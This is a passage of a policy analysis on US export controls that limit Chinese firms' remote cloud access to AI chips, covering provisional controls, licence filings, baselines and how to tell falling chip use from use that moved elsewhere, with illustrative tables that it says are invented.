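BIS asked for comments on the quarterly reports before any company had to send one. The much heavier licence requirement took effect three days after BIS released it for public inspection, before the public could comment. BIS had a sensible reason to move quickly, since a long comment period would have given customers time to sign more contracts.

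But those customers had plenty of warning. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), versions of a bill to control remote access had been before Congress since September 2024. BIS also gave existing services 90 days to obtain a licence, long enough for a company with 5,000 H100s to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Starting the controls immediately therefore did more to prevent new deals than to interrupt current work.

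Officials had some evidence before they acted. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that an American agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips abroad, after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Such a review may have been enough to show that renting was widespread, but it would not give BIS regular figures to compare over time.

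According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Tencent has leased 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia from Oracle. The abandoned cloud proposal would have covered that deal because Oracle is an American provider, but not Tencent's deal with the Japanese provider. To see both deals, BIS would have had to make reporting a condition of buying the chips.

### Provisional controls with a review date

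A government can impose a temporary control and collect reports while it is in force, instead of choosing which to do first. In the worked example, suppose that lifting an unnecessary control after six months halved the loss from 60 to 30. Imposing the control now would then be better whenever the chance that it was necessary exceeded 30 ÷ 130, or 23%.

BIS has attached dates to its rules before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended for one year a rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies. That rule, like the cloud rule, was an interim final rule. The suspension shows that the bureau can change course on a timetable, though a fixed suspension differs from a control that expires unless officials renew it.

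The November rule already has some features of a provisional control. BIS can amend it after the comment period, and it will judge licence applications case by case. But the law firms' summaries mention neither a review date nor any results that would lead BIS to tighten or relax the limit. ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't state what factors will decide these applications, so even the licence decisions may be hard to interpret.

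BIS could add a review after 12 months and publish in advance how it would respond to the main results. The thresholds below are only suggestions.

| Result after 12 months | Response |
|---|---|
| Ten customers account for over 90% of restricted renting | Raise the limit and keep a short notice for smaller customers |
| BIS approves over 90% of applications without conditions | Replace most licences with reports |
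| Several customers just below the limit have the same hidden owner | Add their computing together and investigate the providers |
| Restricted customers move to data centres inside the United States | Require those data centres to report them |
| Most lost renting reappears as smuggled chips | Put more staff into enforcement before tightening the cloud limit |

The duty to report should continue even if BIS lifts the control, because officials would then need the information to see whether renting had resumed.

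A temporary control makes it hard for data centre operators to plan a five-year contract, because the rule may change in one year, and some customers may wait for it to expire. Officials may also renew the control out of habit. They will learn less about demand once it is in force, since a company that expects a refusal may never apply.

### What the new rule's filings could show

ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about 100 more licence applications a year, few enough that one official could read them all carefully. The first applications may be the most useful, because providers that already serve restricted companies must obtain licences by 17 February 2027. If BIS asked each applicant for its monthly chip-hours by customer since January 2026, it would have a record of rentals from before the rule.

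| Source | What BIS could learn | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications | The customer, site and amount of computing above the limit | Customers who stay below the limit, leave or hide |
| Customer checks | Who directly or indirectly owns a data centre's customers | Anything BIS doesn't ask to see; false ownership records |
| Recommender-system reports | Customers who claim the exception and their computing power | Whether they also use the chips to train other models |
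| Monthly reports from five countries | New chips going to American-owned sites | Who rents them afterwards |
| Voluntary disclosures | Past renting that BIS now considers illegal | Companies that prefer to stay silent |

Customer checks could be especially useful if BIS compared a random sample of them with invoices each quarter. BIS could then estimate how often operators misidentify owners. The checks would also give BIS a rough count of customers just below the limit, who need no licence.

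The voluntary disclosures are likely to disappoint, because an operator that honestly described its 2024 business might be admitting a violation. BIS would probably get a better baseline if it promised not to base any penalty solely on historical figures.

Foreign governments may be cautious too. In the rule's summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens import restrictions, among other measures, against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia, for example, may hesitate to share its new data-centre figures if they suggest its enforcement is weak.

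### Choosing a baseline

An evaluator needs to estimate how much renting would have happened without the rule. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, reported a forecast that China's remote access would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the actual figure at the end of 2027 is 1.5 million, renting will be 46% below the forecast, but critics may still call the rule a failure because renting grew by 50%.

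The forecast may be wrong, and other changes could explain the gap. Nvidia's own limit on Chinese renting, which Tom's Hardware describes as a 51% quota for other customers, applies only to new deals, so its effect will grow as old leases end, at about the same time as the effect of the government's rule. In January 2026, the United States also began to allow some sales of H200-class chips to China, under a Federal Register rule that limits them to half the number shipped to American customers for domestic use. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Beijing blocked H200 imports to protect its own chip industry. If either government changed its policy, demand for rented chips could change quickly.

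The baseline should end before November 2026. If customers hurried to reserve chips that month, comparing later months with it would exaggerate the fall. It would be safer to use monthly figures from January to September and a forecast that someone outside BIS fixed before seeing the results.

Data centres inside the United States could serve as an imperfect comparison group, since Nvidia's quota seems to apply worldwide but the rule doesn't cover them. If Chinese customers rented more there and less abroad, the quota alone probably wouldn't explain it. But the evaluator couldn't attribute the whole difference to the rule, because some customers would have switched from data centres abroad to American ones.

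### Telling less use from use that moved

BIS will see a fall in licensed renting whether Chinese developers use less computing or obtain it elsewhere. To tell which has happened, an evaluator has to add up all the main sources of computing. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of H100 equivalents.

| Source | Expected without the rule | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad, above the limit | 1,000 | 400 | −600 |
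| Rented abroad, below the limit | 50 | 150 | +100 |
| Rented inside the United States | 50 | 200 | +150 |
| Smuggled into China | 700 | 800 | +100 |
| Chinese-made chips | 1,000 | 1,050 | +50 |
| Total | 2,800 | 2,600 | −200 |

BIS could truthfully announce that large-scale renting abroad was 60% lower than expected, even though two-thirds of the missing computing had moved elsewhere and the total was only 7% lower.

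The uncertainty about smuggling alone is several times larger than the 200,000 in the bottom row. Analysts can check the total by estimating how much computing Chinese companies' work requires. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used this method to estimate 2.8 million H100 equivalents, close to a colleague's count of 2.7 million from chip supplies. The match provides limited reassurance because the second analyst knew the first answer and describes the method as partly guesswork. Neither method is precise enough to detect a change of 7%.

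Following individual customers would be more informative. BIS could require operators to report when a restricted customer leaves or cuts its use below the limit, then look for the same owner elsewhere. A sudden cluster of new customers renting 700 to 750 H100s would suggest that companies were splitting their work. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest, so an evaluator should also check whether newly separated sites operate independently.

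Prices could also help show whether developers can easily replace rented chips with smuggled ones. Tom's Hardware reported that a server rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 internationally fetched $2.8 million in China in October. If developers can easily make the switch, that price gap shouldn't widen much after the rule. A much wider gap would suggest that they were struggling to do so, although tougher action against smugglers could also widen it.

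Chinese-made chips are harder to account for. Tom's Hardware estimates supply at up to 3.5 million chips in 2026 and says it could more than double the next year, so most of the increase would probably happen even without the cloud rule. An evaluator should look for growth beyond earlier production plans, and for developers that switch after losing access to Nvidia chips. Finished models may help show which chips developers used. According to ChinaTalk, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. If his method is reliable, it could show that a developer had switched to Chinese chips, but it can't distinguish a rented Blackwell chip from a smuggled one.

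BIS also has to record whether it enforced the rule. ChinaTalk doubts that BIS will enforce it, partly because Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over espionage and smuggled chips. If BIS refuses no licences and imposes no penalties for a year, and renting continues unchanged, that will be little evidence of whether an enforced control would work.
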